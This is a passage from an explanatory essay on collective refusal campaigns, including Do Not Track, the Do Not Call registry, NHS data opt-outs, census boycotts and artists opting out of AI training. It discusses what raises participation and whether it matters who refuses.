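| What happened | 92% of people who had signed up reported fewer calls in an early Harris poll | Most sites ignored it, and the group writing the standard closed in 2019 |

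Do Not Track failed even though a quarter of the adult population took part, far more than most refusals attract. Websites could lawfully ignore the request and had little reason to give up advertising income to honor it. A later browser signal, Global Privacy Control, makes a similar request but has legal force in California. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case there that was partly about its failure to honor the signal.

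The number of people who signed up did help Do Not Call politically. In September 2003 a federal court ruled that the Federal Trade Commission had no authority to run the registry. Within days, Congress almost unanimously passed a law to give it that authority, which would have been less likely if only a few thousand people had signed up. The registry has not stopped fraudsters, who ignore it and are often abroad, so its success depends on whether the authorities can find the callers.

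Registering a phone number also avoids Olson's problem, because the person who registers gets fewer calls whether or not the neighbours register. A novelist who opts out of AI training gets no comparable reward. The chatbot doesn't improve for her, and other people can still use it to write imitations of her books.

### What raises participation?

More people refuse when the procedure is easy. During the English opt-out campaign of 2021, far more people used the central opt-out than the one their doctor had to record, although officials had also steered them towards the central one. An easy procedure may attract people just as well when it is useless, as the Instagram message and Do Not Track showed.

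A shared deadline probably increases refusals too. English opt-outs surged around the 2021 deadline and levelled off within months, though the wave of news stories that came with the deadline may account for much of the rise. Users of an AI product rarely face a shared deadline. They can change a setting at any time, which makes it easy to delay.

The evidence that publishing the number of refusers leads more people to refuse is weaker. The census boycott groups collected forms and announced their totals to encourage others, but the totals also showed waverers how few people had refused. In England, more than a million patients had opted out before officials published any statistics, so published totals were not necessary there. They may matter more when refusing is risky and people want to know that they won't be alone.

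Trusted organisations can raise the number quickly by acting for their members or customers. In 2023 Spawning, which ran an opt-out register for artists, reported that people had withdrawn about 80 million images from the training of a future version of Stable Diffusion, mostly through partners such as Shutterstock and ArtStation. Influence can also reduce refusal. The German federal government reported that the census went much more smoothly in towns where well-known people had actively supported it.

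Refusals that an organisation makes for its customers are easier to challenge. When Microsoft announced in 2012 that it would switch on Do Not Track for users of a new browser, advertisers argued that the signal no longer expressed anyone's choice, so they need not respect it. The objection was self-serving, since advertisers had made money for years from people who never chose to be tracked. An AI developer could make the same argument about the Czech online shops whose hosting company refuses crawlers by default.

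The evidence is strongest for the effect of punishment. Demands for money made most of Freiburg's boycotters give up, whereas most English patients who opted out of research, and faced no penalty for it, stayed out for years. But about 95% of patients never opted out, although it was free. Removing the penalty keeps refusers from giving up, but it does not recruit people who had no intention of refusing.

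### Does it matter who refuses?

Some refusals succeed with very few people. Patients' opt-outs had failed to keep their records out of the Foresight model, but one email from doctors' representatives paused work on it. Doctors, unlike patients, control records that the NHS will need again. In the simulated data strikes, small groups with unusual tastes also had more effect for their size than users chosen at random. On this view, an organiser should try to persuade ten medical publishers before a million social media users.

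The amount of data withheld seems to matter more than the number of people refusing when the aim is to deprive a developer of data. Numbers matter more when the aim is a law, because politicians count voters, and ten publishers asking for protection look like a business lobby. Large numbers also gave the British government a reason to abandon its copyright plan, although most respondents to the consultation controlled very little training data.

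The two approaches can conflict. Publishers with valuable archives may settle for licences, which removes the best-placed refusers from a campaign on behalf of everyone else. In Granovetter's model, this is like losing the person with a threshold of 1, because people who were waiting for a large newspaper to hold out may then not refuse either.
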